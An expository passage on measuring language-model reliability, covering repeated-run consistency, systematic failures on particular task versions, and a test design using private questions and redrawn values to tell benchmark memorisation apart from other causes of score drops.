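Running a model several times on the same version of a task shows how consistently the model solves it. Suppose two models both solve 50% of a set of tasks on average. One always solves the same half, while the other has an even chance on every task. Over five runs, the first solves half of the tasks every time, while the second solves only about 3% every time. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, measured this difference on programming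 tasks. The average pass rate overstated how many tasks a model could solve without retries by up to 17.8 percentage points, and the difference was largest for models of middling ability.

Not all failures are random, though. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues point out that near-perfect scores can hide large differences in how often models fail. They found that three models, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, failed systematically on some templates of arithmetic word problems. Because some versions were more likely to cause failures than others, they could concentrate on those and needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with uniform sampling.

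The agent tests point the same way. Li and colleagues reran the JEV model on 2,783 states after five days, and it chose the same action in 96.3% of them. It had been wrong in about 19% of these states. If its errors had been independent from run to run, the two runs would have agreed at most 69% of the time. (A model that writes out its reasoning with some randomness would probably vary more.)

Different models also tended to fail in the same states. In 141 states, all 14 competent fast systems answered the factual questions correctly but chose the wrong action. No such states would be expected by chance. Half of these systems are versions of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, so they may share its weaknesses. But GPT-6.1, a different model, was right in only 40% of those states. Some answer keys are also too strict, because between 5% and 42% of a system's "wrong" actions in the simulators were as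 good as the listed ones.

Even systematic failures can have causes other than memory. In another experiment, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 new states in which an ordered list of rules determined the action. JEV chose correctly every time when given a list of eight facts, four of them irrelevant to the rules, but only 79% of the time when it had to find the facts in the history. Adding a list of the four relevant facts to the history raised this to 97%. Because the states were new, recall of the test items cannot explain the errors. The model could read the facts and apply the rules separately, but often failed when it had to do both together.

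To tell the explanations apart, a tester can write private questions of the same type and difficulty as a public set, redraw the names and numbers in both sets by the same method, and run every version several times.

| Explanation | Repeats of one version | Public originals and their redraws | Private originals and their redraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random unreliability | Often mixed | Same average | Same average |
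| Memorised questions | Originals consistently right | Originals score higher | Same average |
| Redraws are harder | Mixed or consistent | Originals score higher | Originals score higher |
| Trouble with particular values or wording | Certain versions fail consistently | Same average | Same average |

Suppose a model scores 96% on the public originals and 88% on their redraws, but 90% on the private originals and 88% on theirs. Redrawing lowers the score by two points even when the model cannot have seen the original, so the other six points of the public drop probably come from familiarity with the public questions. With 200 questions in each set, and a standard deviation of 25 points in the difference between an original and its redraws, the standard error of this six-point estimate is 2.5 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. With only 50 questions in each set, the standard error would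 be 5 points, and the same estimate could plausibly be chance.

This design detects memorised questions better than memorised patterns, because a model can apply a familiar method to both private questions and redraws. To detect memorised patterns, the tester needs a rule change that makes the familiar method give the wrong answer, and a control that adds an equally long rule without changing the answer. If the model fails consistently only when the answer changes, but can state the new rule correctly, it has processed the rule but still used the old method.
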